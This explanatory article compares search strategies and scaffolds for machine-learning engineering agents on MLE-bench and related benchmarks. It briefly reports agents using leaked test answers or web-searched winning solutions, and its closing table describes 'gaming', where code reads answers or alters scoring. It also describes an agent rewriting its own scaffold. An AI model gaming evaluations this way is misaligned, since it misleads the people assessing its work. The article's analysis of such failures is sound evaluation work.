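Ranks are safer than rescaled scores when one candidate does very badly. Suppose three candidates have log losses of 0.11, 0.12 and 5.0, where lower is better. After rescaling, the first two score 1 and 0.998, so a search that uses scores barely distinguishes them. With ranks, the third candidate's failure doesn't affect the other two.

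The rank formula also becomes less greedy as the population grows. With 100 candidates and the same temperature, the best has a 6% chance of being the next parent, and the top ten together have 47%. AIRA2 therefore often selects programs that are good but not the best, and in 15% of cases it combines two of them.

One of AIRA2's attempts at predicting magnetic interactions between pairs of atoms shows why this can help. At step 14 the agent added a second quantity for its network to predict, and the validation score fell. Under AIDE's rule, the agent would have gone back to the program from step 13, but AIRA2 extended the worse program. The agent found in the logs that training had taken only 15 minutes of the nine hours available and that the error was still falling, so it trained a larger network for longer. The result was good enough for bronze. A crossover with the data preparation from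 a much weaker program then raised it to silver, and it eventually reached gold.

### Passing information between branches

In an ordinary tree, a program is built only from the ideas in its ancestors, so a useful trick in one branch never reaches the others. Crossover is one way to fix this. *MLEvolve* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the tree but lets the prompt for a new program include programs from elsewhere in the tree.

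The prompt's contents depend on how the search is going. If a branch goes three steps without beating its own best score, the model gets the branch's recent history and has to work out which changes helped. Later in the attempt, it also gets the best programs from other branches. If six steps pass without a new best score overall, the scaffold starts a new branch that combines the strongest ideas from several old ones. In one attempt at identifying birds from recordings, the model gave a stuck branch a loss function (the measure of error that training is meant to reduce) from another branch. This function gave less weight to the many easy cases in which a bird was absent.

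MLEvolve also becomes greedier with time. From halfway through the attempt, it increasingly skips the tree search and picks one of the three best programs. By 70% of the time limit, it does so in four steps out of five.

With Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12 hours per attempt, MLEvolve won medals on 65.3% of all 75 tasks. The evidence that its search was responsible is weaker. On MLE-bench Lite, replacing the search with standard Monte Carlo tree search lowered the medal rate from 81.8% to 68.2%, a difference of three tasks out of 22. In a separate test on nine tasks, removing references to other branches lowered the medal rate from 66.7% to 55.6%, a difference of one task. Removing the branch's own history lowered it to 33.3%, so remembering what has already failed may matter more than borrowing from other branches.

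### Why AIDE's operators were the limit

Toledo and colleagues wanted to know which part of AIDE limited its performance. They combined greedy, Monte Carlo and evolutionary policies with AIDE's operators, and then with a new set of operators. They ran these agents on MLE-bench Lite with the usual 24 hours per attempt, using mostly DeepSeek R1 and partly OpenAI's o3 as the backbone model.

With AIDE's operators, the more advanced policies, Monte Carlo tree search and evolutionary search, gave no advantage. Monte Carlo tree search had about the same medal rate whether c was 0, 0.25 or 0.75.

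The new operators differ from AIDE's in three ways. They prompt the model for simple ideas at first and more ambitious ones as a candidate accumulates children. They also limit the summary to what is relevant to the operator. When the model writes a new draft or improvement, it sees notes on the siblings so that it tries something different, and when it makes a repair, it sees the whole chain of earlier repairs so that it doesn't undo and redo the same fix. Finally, the prompts encourage the model to reason at length before it answers, and its output roughly doubled.

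With the greedy policy and DeepSeek R1, the new operators raised the medal rate from 39.8% to 45.5%. Switching from greedy to Monte Carlo tree search then raised it to 47%. With o3, the two policies had similar medal rates. The best combination of policy and operators reached 47.7%, compared with 39.6% for AIDE, the previous best.

The new operators' gain of 5.7 points is probably real, but the 1.5 points added by Monte Carlo tree search may be noise. In a later test of the greedy agent with o3, the medal rate over 20 runs had a standard error of 1.5 points. If the other agents vary about as much, the difference between two of them has a standard error of about 2.1 points.

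A plausible explanation is that a policy can only choose where to apply an operator. If the model makes much the same change whichever program it receives, the policy's choice of program matters little. The new operators should produce more varied candidates and so give the policy more to choose from. But Toledo and colleagues changed three things at once, and one of them doubled the amount of text the model generated, so some of the gain may come from longer reasoning.

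Hambardzumyan and colleagues add that noisy validation scores make the result harder to interpret. Using the scores more cleverly helps little if they are unreliable, so advanced policies might have done better with cleaner scores. Toledo and colleagues found that picking the final program by its test score would have added 9 to 13 points to the medal rate, so the noise was considerable.

Running longer didn't give the more exploratory policy an advantage. In a 90-hour repeat of the experiment, AIDE levelled off, while the greedy and Monte Carlo agents with the new operators improved at about the same rate for the first 50 hours. After that, the Monte Carlo agent got worse, and the greedy agent peaked at about 53% before it also declined.

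The software around the search also had a large effect. When Toledo and colleagues ran AIDE with o1-preview in their own computing environment, it won medals in 45.9% of attempts, compared with the 35.2% OpenAI had reported on the same tasks. This 10.7-point gain is nearly twice what the new operators added. Later, a faster file system, local copies of pretrained models and a higher reasoning setting for o3 raised the best result on these tasks from 47.7% to 55.0%.

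### Eight workers with and without a shared population

AIRA2 goes further with both parts. Its operators are agents, so the model can inspect the data, run small experiments and fix its own errors before it submits a candidate. Agent operators scored 5.5 percentile-rank points higher than single-prompt operators after three hours, but only 2.3 points higher after 72. Given enough time, the evolutionary search made up for most of the difference by passing error messages and results from one prompt to the next.

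AIRA2 normally runs eight workers, each with its own GPU, that share one population of candidates. When a worker finishes a candidate, the scaffold scores it on held-out data that the workers can't see. The worker immediately gets a new parent, so a slow training run never holds up the other seven workers.

To test whether sharing matters, Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran eight workers without a population. Each worker repeatedly wrote a candidate from scratch and handed it in, keeping no memory of earlier ones. At the end, the scaffold submitted the candidate with the best validation score. This is best-of-k by self-selection within a single attempt, where k is the number of candidates the workers finish in the time allowed. All versions used Gemini 3.0 Pro on 30 MLE-bench tasks, mostly of medium complexity, with three runs per task. The table gives the mean percentile rank.

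| Version | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight workers, shared population | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Four workers, shared population | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| Eight workers, every candidate from scratch | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| One worker with a population | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |

The eight independent workers did well early on, but they gained only 1.2 points between 24 and 72 hours and ended close to a single worker that could build on its own results. Eight workers that shared a population gained 4.2 points over the same period. The slowdown without sharing is consistent with the diminishing returns from repeated independent attempts.

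Each figure in the table has a standard error of about 3.5 to 4 points. If the versions were independent samples, the lead of 7.8 points at 24 hours would be about 1.6 standard errors of the difference, and the lead of 10.8 points at 72 hours about 2.2. This probably understates the evidence, because most of the spread comes from differences between tasks, and every version ran on the same 30 tasks. Comparing the versions task by task would be more precise.

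A bigger problem is that the independent workers couldn't improve their own programs or see each other's. The comparison therefore combines the benefit of sharing with the benefit of refining a program at all. Separating them would require running eight single-worker searches, each with its own population, and submitting the program with the best validation score. The published results don't include this setup, which could do much better than 65.2, since it would pick the best of eight searches that average 63.5 each.

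The result may also depend on the type of agent. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) reports that the choice of search strategy, including fully independent attempts, made very little difference for coding agents given the same 24-hour budget.

### The same GPU-hours, divided differently

Eight workers use eight times as much computing per hour as one, so Hambardzumyan and colleagues also compared the two setups at equal GPU-hours. After 24 GPU-hours, which is three hours for eight workers or a day for one, the eight workers led by 3.1 points. The reported lead grew to 5.2 points at 96 GPU-hours and 7.5 at 144.

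The later figures probably overstate the advantage. According to the paper, every run lasted 72 hours, so a single worker could use at most 72 GPU-hours. The 5.2 points match, within rounding, the difference between the average scores on the 30 tasks of eight workers after 12 hours (68.8) and one worker after 72 hours (63.5). The single worker's final score seems to have been carried forward while the eight workers received more computing. The budgets were last equal at 72 GPU-hours, when the eight workers had been running for nine hours. Their score was presumably between the 59.9 they had at three hours and the 68.8 they had at 12, so their lead was at most about five points.

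An early lead for eight workers is still surprising, because a single worker can draw on all earlier programs when writing each new one, while eight workers start eight programs without knowing how the others will turn out. Hambardzumyan and colleagues suggest that the variety itself helps. Several workers can try different changes to the same parent at once, and the population is less likely to settle on one mediocre approach.

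### A formula for workers and hours

Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a formula to the results for one, two, four and eight workers. For N workers and t hours, the predicted percentile rank is

P = 100 × g / (g + 1), where g = α × log(γt + 1) × log(βN + 1),

with α = 0.973, γ = 2.631 and β = 4.854. The paper doesn't specify the base of the logarithms, but the constants reproduce the measured results only with base 10. With natural logarithms, one worker would reach 88 after 24 hours, far above the measured 56.8.

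For eight workers and 24 hours, γt + 1 is 64.1 and βN + 1 is 39.8, and their logarithms are 1.81 and 1.60. Multiplying the two logarithms together and then by 0.973 gives g = 2.81, so P = 100 × 2.81 / 3.81, or about 74. The table compares other predictions with the measurements.

| Workers | 3 hours: predicted / measured | 24 hours: predicted / measured | 72 hours: predicted / measured |
|---|---|---|---|
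| 1 | 41.5 / 41.3 | 57.4 / 56.8 | 63.0 / 63.5 |
| 4 | 54.7 / 56.9 | 69.7 / 71.2 | 74.4 / 76.5 |
| 8 | 59.6 / 59.9 | 73.8 / 71.8 | 78.0 / 76.0 |

The formula fits closely overall, but its predictions are too low for four workers and, from 24 hours on, too high for eight. It predicts that going from four to eight workers adds about four points at both 24 and 72 hours. The measured changes were +0.6 and −0.5, respectively, so these data show little sign of a benefit beyond four workers once the search has run for 24 hours.

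The formula can also help divide a fixed budget of C GPU-hours. The best number of workers is √(γC/β), rounded to a whole number, with the hours split equally among them. For 24 GPU-hours this gives four workers for six hours and a predicted percentile rank of 61.0, compared with 59.6 for eight workers for three hours and 57.4 for one worker for 24 hours. For 192 GPU-hours it gives ten workers for about 19 hours, but eight workers for 24 hours have the same predicted rank of 73.8. The exact number matters little unless it is extreme, as with one worker for 192 hours, which has a predicted rank of only 66.9.

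Extrapolating much further would be risky, because the formula assumes that the score approaches 100 as workers or hours increase. Hambardzumyan and colleagues chose this property before fitting the constants, and results on some tasks contradict it. On a task to detect toxic comments without bias against particular groups, eight workers were at the 8th percentile after three hours and still there after 72. On a task to predict the course of a lung disease, their mean percentile rank fell from 13.9 to 12.5. The average over all 30 tasks can't approach 100 unless scores on tasks like these rise.

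Changing the backbone model requires refitting some of the formula's constants. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Hambardzumyan and colleagues kept β, on the assumption that it reflects how the workers cooperate, and refitted α and γ using runs with one and two workers. The new formula predicted the results for eight workers with a typical error of 3.6 points. The error was larger at the start, where the formula gives 62 after three hours but the measured figure was 71.7. Gemini 3.1 Pro made most of its gains in the first few hours, which changes the recommended split of 192 GPU-hours from ten workers for 19 hours to four workers for 48 hours.

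## Separating the scaffold's contribution from the model's

A new agent that wins more medals than an old one usually has a newer backbone model and different hardware as well as a different scaffold. To measure the scaffold's contribution, an evaluator has to run both scaffolds with the same model, on the same hardware, for the same time and on the same tasks. Comparing parts of a scaffold, such as its search policy or its operators, requires the same controls.

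### Comparing scaffolds task by task

Tasks vary so much in difficulty that an average over a whole benchmark can hide a real difference. In this invented example, two scaffolds use the same model on three tasks, and each cell gives a mean percentile rank.

| Task | Scaffold A | Scaffold B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95 | 92 | 3 |
| Medium | 60 | 52 | 8 |
| Hard | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| Mean | 58.3 | 52.7 | 5.7 |

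A leads on all three tasks, and the mean of the three differences is 5.7 points with a standard error of 1.5. An evaluator who treats the two columns as unrelated samples gets the same difference with a standard error of about 31, which is too large to show that A is better.

In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Kirill Brilliantov, Alejandro Hernández-Cano and Emmanuel Abbé, of the Swiss university EPFL and Apple, compare scaffolds in this way. For each task they subtract B's mean over its runs from A's, and then they average over all T tasks:

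Δ = (1/T) × the sum over tasks of (A's mean on the task − B's mean on the task).

The 95% interval for the difference between two scaffolds comes from repeatedly resampling the runs within each task while keeping the set of tasks fixed. The difference counts as significant if the interval excludes zero. The interval accounts for random variation between runs but not for the choice of tasks. A significant result therefore means that one scaffold is better on these tasks, and a claim about machine learning engineering in general would need a wider interval.

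### What a leaderboard row mixes together

OpenAI's leaderboard for MLE-bench lists each agent's models, medal rates, running time and date, and whether the developers have released the code. It has no column for hardware. These are some of its entries as of April 2026.

| Agent | Model | Hours | Medal rate | Developers report using leaked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disarray | Four models from three companies | 24 | 77.8% | yes |
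| LoongFlow | Gemini 3 Flash | 24 | 62.7% | yes |
| MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro | 12 | 61.3% | – |
| PiEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro, some GPT-5 | 24 | 61.3% | – |
| PiEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro, some GPT-5 | 12 | 52.0% | – |
| Famou-Agent 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 59.6% | – |
| MLE-STAR-Pro-1.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 44.0% | – |
| Famou-Agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 43.6% | – |

According to a footnote, OpenAI marks an entry in the last column only when its developers disclose that the agent used leaked test answers, so a dash doesn't rule out leakage. OpenAI lists four tasks whose data reveals the answers. They could add at most 5.3 points to a medal rate, so they can't explain all of Disarray's 16-point lead over MLEvolve. But Disarray also used four models and had twice the time, and its developers haven't released the code. The column also doesn't cover a kind of leakage that Jin and colleagues describe,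 in which an agent finds a competition's winning solutions through web search or a knowledge base built from Kaggle.

Another footnote marks entries with incomplete runs. OpenAI fills the gaps with failing scores, which can make those entries too low.

Three entries used Gemini 2.5 Pro for 24 hours, and their medal rates range from 43.6% to 59.6%. The scaffolds may not account for all of this 16-point gap, because the developers may also have used different machines and given their agents different reference material. Toledo and colleagues gained 10.7 points on the low-complexity tasks just by running AIDE with the same model in their own computing environment. The two PiEvolve entries are easier to compare because they have the same date and models. They suggest that going from 12 to 24 hours added about nine points, provided that the developers changed nothing else.

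### GPT-4o under three scaffolds

Chan and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison in 2024. They ran GPT-4o for up to 24 hours on identical machines with AIDE and two general-purpose scaffolds: OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, and MLAB, which came with the earlier benchmark MLAgentBench.

| Scaffold | Valid submissions | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 54.9% | 8.7% ± 0.5 |
| OpenHands | 52.0% | 4.4% ± 1.4 |
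| MLAB | 44.3% | 0.8% ± 0.5 |

AIDE won about twice as many medals as OpenHands and 11 times as many as MLAB. Invalid submissions explain little of this difference, because OpenHands produced nearly as many valid ones as AIDE.

The three scaffolds had the same 24-hour limit but used very different amounts of it, which explains more of the gap between them. OpenHands and MLAB often ended an attempt early, sometimes within minutes, although the prompt told the model to keep improving its score for the full 24 hours. AIDE keeps requesting improvements until the time runs out or it has 500 candidates. A simple loop that prompted the model to continue might have closed much of the gap. MLAB also often opened files thousands of lines long, which filled the model's context window.

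Chan and colleagues also ran AIDE with different models. The medal rate was 3.0% with Llama 3.1 405B, 7.6% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 8.7% with GPT-4o and 16.9% with o1-preview. At that time, a poor choice of scaffold could lower the medal rate as much as a poor choice of model.

### Letting the model run its own code

In AIDE, the model only writes programs, and the scaffold runs them. A coding environment instead lets the model read files, run commands and fix errors as it goes.

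Brilliantov and colleagues compared the two approaches, giving each attempt six hours on one A100 GPU. In the chat version, the model got the task description and a summary of the data and had to reply with a complete program. If the program failed, the scaffold sent back the error message and prompted the model for a corrected version. In the coding version, called Oneshot, the model could explore the data and run small tests before a single full training run.

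This change had the largest effect in Brilliantov and colleagues' study. It greatly helped GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, two large open-weight models, and also helped Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller model from Google. The preview releases of DeepSeek V4 gained almost nothing, but the final releases clearly benefited. The researchers suggest that DeepSeek had trained the final releases much more on this kind of work. If so, the gain depends on both the scaffold and the model, since the tools help only a model that can use them well.

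A better scaffold also improved oneshot sessions. With GLM 5.2, a single session won medals in 36.8% of attempts. Adding six features together, including a search tool for pretrained models and stricter advice on validation, raised this significantly, to 41.8%. Almost none of the features had a clear effect by itself.

### Four search strategies

Brilliantov and colleagues then used whole Oneshot sessions as the candidates in a search. They ran GLM 5.2 for 24 hours on 29 MLE-bench tasks, mostly of medium complexity, with four strategies:

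- *Chain* always extends the latest candidate.
- *Greedy* extends the one with the best validation score.
- *UCB1* balances good scores against unexplored candidates.
- *Best-of-N* starts every session from scratch and submits the result with the best validation score.

For UCB1, each candidate gets the value

R = r + 0.75 × √(ln(V + 1) / (m + 1)),

where V is the number of candidates so far and m is how many children this one has. The scaffold takes the best score among the candidate and its descendants, and r is that score's rank, scaled so that the worst is 0 and the best is 1. In the earlier example with candidates A, A1, A2, B and C, A1 gets 1 + 0.75 × √(ln 6 / 1) = 2.00, A gets 1.58 and B gets 1.50. UCB1 therefore extends A1, as AIDE would, whereas the Monte Carlo rule, which uses averages, moved to B.

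No strategy was significantly better than another. The largest difference in percentile rank was UCB1's 2.71-point lead over Best-of-N, with an interval from −1.44 to 6.60. The largest difference in medal rate was 5.3 points.

These results don't show that the strategies are equally good. With only three or four runs per task, the study could easily miss an advantage of three or four points, and it could not have detected one as small as the 1.5 points that Toledo and colleagues gained from Monte Carlo tree search. The searches were also small, and a search policy can make little difference when it makes only a handful of choices. An attempt might contain as few as four candidates if each session ran for the full six hours, although many sessions ended early. In the logs of Ko and colleagues, AIDE ran about 145 candidates per attempt.

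### One long session

Brilliantov and colleagues also removed the search. Their agent, Malena, works in a single coding session that lasts the full 24 hours. Whenever the model stops, the scaffold reports the remaining time and prompts it to continue. The model can register any number of submissions, check the hardware and the clock, and run jobs in the background.

Malena reached a mean percentile rank of 69.3 and a medal rate of 59.4%. The table gives its lead over each search strategy, with 95% intervals.

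| Compared with | Lead in percentile rank | Lead in medal rate |
|---|---|---|
| UCB1 | 2.4 (−1.1 to 5.9) | 6.6 (0.4 to 12.9) |
| Greedy | 3.1 (−0.4 to 6.7) | 6.6 (0.5 to 12.8) |
| Chain | 4.6 (1.0 to 8.4) | 7.7 (1.1 to 14.8) |
| Best-of-N | 5.1 (1.3 to 9.0) | 11.9 (5.6 to 18.6) |

The leading method's advantage over Best-of-N is convincing. Its medal leads over UCB1 and greedy are barely significant, and its percentile leads over them are not significant, so these data are stronger evidence that it is at least as good as those two than that it is better.

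Changes to even this small scaffold affected the medal rate, which fell from 59.4% to 50.6% without the status and background-job tools. Automatic messages about the elapsed time, sent at four points during the attempt, lowered it to 48.9%. Both drops are significant and larger than any difference between the four search strategies. Removing only the background-job tool made no clear difference, so the status tool was probably the useful one.

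A 24-hour session could also exceed the model's context window. To test how much this matters, Brilliantov and colleagues cut GLM 5.2's window from a million tokens to 64,000 on ten harder tasks, which forced the scaffold to summarise and discard most of the conversation about ten times per attempt. The medal rate fell from 57.5% to 50.0%, but with 40 attempts per version, the drop could be due to chance.

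### Delegation and messages between agents

Many scaffolds divide the work among several agents. Brilliantov and colleagues tested two ways of doing this on 14 tasks of moderate difficulty for the models. When they encouraged Malena to delegate to subagents, its medal rate fell from 55.7% to 45.2%, though the interval for this difference just includes zero.

Three Malena sessions working in parallel on one machine did about as well as a single session. When they could send each other messages, the medal rate dropped to 33.3%, which is 22.4 points below the single session (interval 10.8 to 33.7). In a 12-hour test with slightly different settings, the drop was much smaller and not significant.

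This is evidence against only one simple form of teamwork between agents, in which they send each other messages. The three sessions competed for the same GPU and received messages only at the end of a turn. AIRA2's workers each had their own GPU and shared finished programs instead of messages.

### One model, five scaffolds

Brilliantov and colleagues next compared Malena with four published scaffolds on 30 tasks, after repairing four tasks with missing or leaked data. Two of the scaffolds, MLEvolve and *ScienceFlow*'s agent, appeared in earlier sections. The other two are AiScientist and Arbor. AiScientist is a single agent that keeps its notes in shared files and can call on subagents. In Arbor, a coordinator maintains a tree of ideas and sends each one to another agent to test. Every scaffold had the same hardware and 24 hours, and each selected its own submission. The table gives medal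 rates.

| Scaffold | Kimi K3 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malena | 60.0% | 62.5% | 44.4% | 17.8% |
| Arbor | 60.0% | 45.8% | 50.0% | – |
| AiScientist | 52.2% | 47.1% | 45.6% | 20.0% |
| MLEvolve | 50.0% | 39.2% | 26.7% | 22.2% |
| ScienceFlow | – | 24.4% | 34.4% | – |

With GLM 5.2, Malena's medal rate was 15.4 points higher than that of AiScientist, the next best scaffold, with an interval from 8.7 to 21.9. Malena's rate was higher on 12 tasks, lower on one and equal on 17. With Kimi K3, Malena and Arbor had the same medal rate, but Malena's mean percentile rank was 4.3 points higher. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, Arbor had the highest medal rate, but its lead over Malena was not significant.

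With Gemma, the weakest model, MLEvolve came first. Its 10.5-point lead over Malena in percentile rank was significant, but its 4.4-point lead in medal rate was not. A weak model seems to benefit from a scaffold that controls when it drafts, debugs and improves solutions.

The results for Gemma and GLM 5.2 also show why a gain may have no single correct division between model and scaffold. Moving from MLEvolve with Gemma to Malena with GLM 5.2 raises the medal rate from 22.2% to 62.5%, a gain of 40.3 points. The shares depend on the order of the changes:

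| Order | Credited to the model | Credited to the scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Change the model first | +17.0 | +23.3 |
| Change the scaffold first | +44.7 | −4.4 |

Both rows are correct, but reporting only one is misleading, so it's better to publish all four combinations of model and scaffold.

### How far to trust the matched comparison

Brilliantov and colleagues built Malena, so they may have tuned it more carefully than the other systems, a problem they acknowledge. To address it, they repaired faults that stopped MLEvolve and ScienceFlow from working with GLM 5.2. They also tested several other settings for ScienceFlow and Arbor, none of which made a clear difference.

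A test by Brilliantov and colleagues shows how much reasoning effort can affect a scaffold's results. On ten tasks with DeepSeek V4 Flash, MLEvolve won no medals at maximum effort but won them in 25% of attempts at medium effort. At medium effort, the model wrote about a fifth as much reasoning per call, so MLEvolve could produce 63 candidates per attempt instead of 19. They therefore used medium effort for MLEvolve with DeepSeek V4 Flash. They attribute the problem to this particular model and kept maximum effort for MLEvolve with the other models. A lower setting might have improved those results too, though by less.

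ScienceFlow scored 24.4% with GLM 5.2, far below the 70.2% its developers report. Much of the gap may come from the choice of tasks, since only five of these 30 are low-complexity, compared with 22 of the full 75. But the gap is big enough to suggest that the scaffold also depends on settings or a model that this comparison didn't use.

The budgets matched in time and hardware but not in spending on the language model. With GLM 5.2, an attempt by Malena cost about $12 in model usage and one by AiScientist about $2, because Malena resends its whole conversation at every turn. Renting the GPU for 24 hours cost $24 to $85, so the gap in total cost was proportionally much smaller.

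A second benchmark, NatureBench, gave a similar but less decisive result. It tests whether agents can beat the published results of recent papers in Nature journals. On 40 of its tasks, Malena succeeded in 21.7% of attempts with GLM 5.2, compared with 17.5% for AiScientist and 10.8% for MLEvolve. With Kimi K3, Malena and AiScientist were about equal, at 26.7% and 27.1%, and MLEvolve reached 11.7%. Here agents could request test scores as often as they liked, and the best score counted. MLEvolve made about half as many requests as the other two, which probably put it at a disadvantage.

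### What the model does without a search policy

Brilliantov and colleagues studied how Malena worked without a search policy by saving its code at many points during attempts at ten tasks and having GLM 5.2 label the techniques in each version. They did the same for MLEvolve and AiScientist.

Malena usually settled on one pipeline and then improved its parts. In one attempt to identify individual whales from photographs, it fixed the overall design within the first 17 of 80 saved versions. It trained a network to turn each photograph into a list of numbers, which it used to look up the most similar known whales. In the other 63 versions, Malena tried other networks and larger images, adjusted the threshold for declaring a whale new, and combined several models. It could reuse its data loading, validation split and trained networks throughout, whereas a search over complete programs often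 rebuilds them.

Malena focused more on combining models late in an attempt, while MLEvolve's mix of techniques hardly changed after the first tenth of an attempt. Malena also used about as many rare techniques as MLEvolve, so working in a single session didn't limit it to standard ones.

This makes it plausible that a strong model can do much of what a search policy does. But it doesn't prove that this behaviour caused the higher scores, and one of the models under study produced the labels.

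### Does this contradict the case for shared search?

In the AIRA2 experiment, eight workers that shared a population beat eight that always started from scratch by 7.8 percentile-rank points after 24 hours. Brilliantov and colleagues, however, found no significant advantage for search over independent sessions. Their 29 tasks all came from AIRA2's 30, so the choice of tasks can't explain the difference between the two results.

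The amount of compute probably explains much of the difference between the two results. AIRA2's eight workers use 192 GPU-hours in a day, while Brilliantov and colleagues used 24. AIRA2 reached 24 GPU-hours after three hours, when its shared population led the independent attempts by 5.2 points. That is within the interval Brilliantov and colleagues report for UCB1's lead over Best-of-N (−1.44 to 6.60). The independent attempts also started well and then slowed down in both studies. A 24-hour test on one GPU may end before the difference becomes clear.

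The models and search methods differed too. AIRA2 used Gemini 3.0 Pro and ran eight experiments at once, while Brilliantov and colleagues used GLM 5.2 and ran one session after another. Neither study ran its own model with the other's search method.

Malena's significant lead over Best-of-N supports AIRA2's main point, because a Malena session builds on its own earlier work for 24 hours, while Best-of-N starts from scratch on each attempt. Together, the two studies suggest that building on earlier results helps, and that a strong model may be able to organise this itself.

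### An agent that rewrote its own scaffold

People designed all the scaffolds above. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues at Weco AI, the company behind AIDE, had an agent design scaffolds instead in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026). They call their system AIDE².

AIDE² has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve programs for a set of tasks in machine learning, algorithm design and the design of AI agents. Each task has a fixed dollar budget for both the model and computing. The agent sees one set of scores while it works, and a separate hidden set determines its grade. In the outer loop, another agent reads the inner agent's code and past grades and proposes a rewrite. If the new version gets a higher grade than the best so far, it becomes the starting point for the next rewrite.

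Srikanth and colleagues kept the models fixed, with Gemini 3 Flash in the inner loop and Claude Opus 4.7 in the outer loop. The inner loop started from a stripped-down version of AIDE. Over eight days, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco AI's own research agent, a product its staff had developed over two years, scored 0.749. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites.

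The final grade is probably too high, because it is the best of up to 100 noisy measurements and so tends to include some luck. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the agents on four outside benchmarks not used in the selection. The table gives means and standard errors.

| Benchmark | Starting scaffold | Final scaffold | Weco AI's product |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests), contest score | 1536 ± 33 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
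| MLE-bench Lite, percentile rank | 67.8 ± 0.6 | 72.2 ± 1.1 | 70.8 ± 0.7 |
| FML-Bench (machine learning research), improvement | 15.0% ± 0.9 | 19.9% ± 1.1 | 19.6% ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2 (forecasting), gain in skill | 0.26 ± 0.21 | 0.79 ± 0.01 | 0.40 ± 0.19 |

The final scaffold beat the starting one on all four benchmarks, but its lead over Weco AI's product is clear only on ALE-Bench. The lead is about one standard error on MLE-bench Lite and negligible on FML-Bench, and the weather benchmark is a single task with three runs per agent. Weco AI has a commercial interest in presenting its product as a strong baseline. The product scored higher than six other agents on FML-Bench, but the margins between the leaders were small compared with the noise.

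The rewrites changed both the search and the prompts. The new agent labels each draft with one of five approaches, such as "conservative" or "ensemble", and usually chooses which approach to extend with a UCB1 rule. Every five steps, it also continues the best program so far under a different approach. Its prompts contain a short summary instead of the full history, so by the end of an MLE-bench attempt they were about one-seventh as long. Under a fixed dollar budget, shorter prompts can allow more steps.

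Part of that gain came from fixing a weakness in the stripped-down starting version, which put the code and output of every earlier candidate into each prompt. AIDE as published in 2025 kept its prompts short with a summary, so the outer loop may have reproduced something that AIDE's developers already knew. Srikanth and colleagues didn't test the accepted changes separately, so they don't know which ones produced the improvement.

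Another experiment tested whether an improved agent is better at improving agents. It compared the version from step 47 with the product, each running the outer loop, with three runs of 50 steps each. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782, so the improved agent showed no advantage.

Srikanth and colleagues ran the starting and final scaffolds with three models, at $20 per attempt. On ALE-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 with the final scaffold, while Claude Fable 5, a much stronger model, scored 1796 with the starting scaffold. Some of the starting scaffold's ALE-Bench runs ended early because its prompts exceeded the context window, which accounts for part of the difference between the scaffolds. The gains were smaller on MLE-bench Lite, where Claude Fable 5, the best of the three models, scored about the same with either scaffold.

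## Choosing the one submission from held-out scores

An attempt can produce dozens of candidate solutions, but only one goes to the grader. Most scaffolds submit the candidate with the best validation score. That score usually overstates how good the candidate is, and another candidate from the same attempt is often better.

### Why the best validation score is too high

A validation score reflects both a candidate's quality and luck, such as which rows ended up in the validation data. Even if each candidate is as likely to be lucky as unlucky, the one with the highest score probably had good luck, because good luck raises scores. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

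The size of the effect is easy to calculate for normal distributions. Suppose that the candidates' true quality, meaning their score on unlimited test data, has a standard deviation of s, and that luck adds independent noise with a standard deviation of t. The validation scores then have a standard deviation of √(s² + t²). The best of k scores is on average m × √(s² + t²) above the mean, where m is the expected maximum from the earlier table (1.42 for k = 8). Only a fraction s²/(s² + t²) of that lead is real on average, because this is the share of the variance that comes from quality. So

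expected true gain = m × √(s² + t²) × s²/(s² + t²) = m × s²/√(s² + t²).

With eight candidates and s = t = 1, the winner's validation score is 2.01 above average, but its true quality is only 1.01 above average. Choosing by true quality would give a candidate 1.42 above average, so choosing by validation score loses 0.42. The table gives these quantities for other amounts of noise, with s = 1 and eight candidates.

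| Noise (t) | Winner's apparent lead | Winner's true lead | Loss compared with a perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.59 | 1.27 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 2.01 | 1.01 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 3.18 | 0.64 | 0.79 |

With 100 candidates and t = 1, the winner's held-out score is 3.55 above average, while its true score is 1.77 above. Both the exaggeration and the true gain are larger than with fewer candidates. In this model, extra candidates never make the submission worse on average. If test scores fall as a search goes on, the cause must be something other than equal, independent noise.

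Some scores may be noisier than others, because many agents write their own validation code, and one candidate may use a careful procedure while another uses a small sample. Suppose candidate A scores 2.0 above average with t = 1, and candidate B scores 2.5 above average with t = 2. On average, half of A's lead is real, but only a fifth of B's is. A scaffold that compares raw scores therefore submits B, even though B's expected true lead is 0.5 and A's is 1.0.

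### Noise, overfitting, bugs and gaming

Noise is only one reason a validation score can be too high. The other causes leave different traces, which an evaluator can look for after the attempt.

| Cause | What goes wrong | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The validation data is small, or training varies from run to run | The same program gets a different score on a new split. Averaged over all candidates, validation and test scores agree |
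| Overfitting through reuse | The search keeps changes that happen to suit the same validation rows | The score on those rows keeps rising while the score on fresh rows levels off or falls |
| Buggy evaluation code | The program calculates or reports the wrong score | The score jumps, often to a perfect value, without a change to the model that could explain it |
| Gaming | The code raises the score without making better predictions | The code reads or looks up the answers, or alters the scoring |

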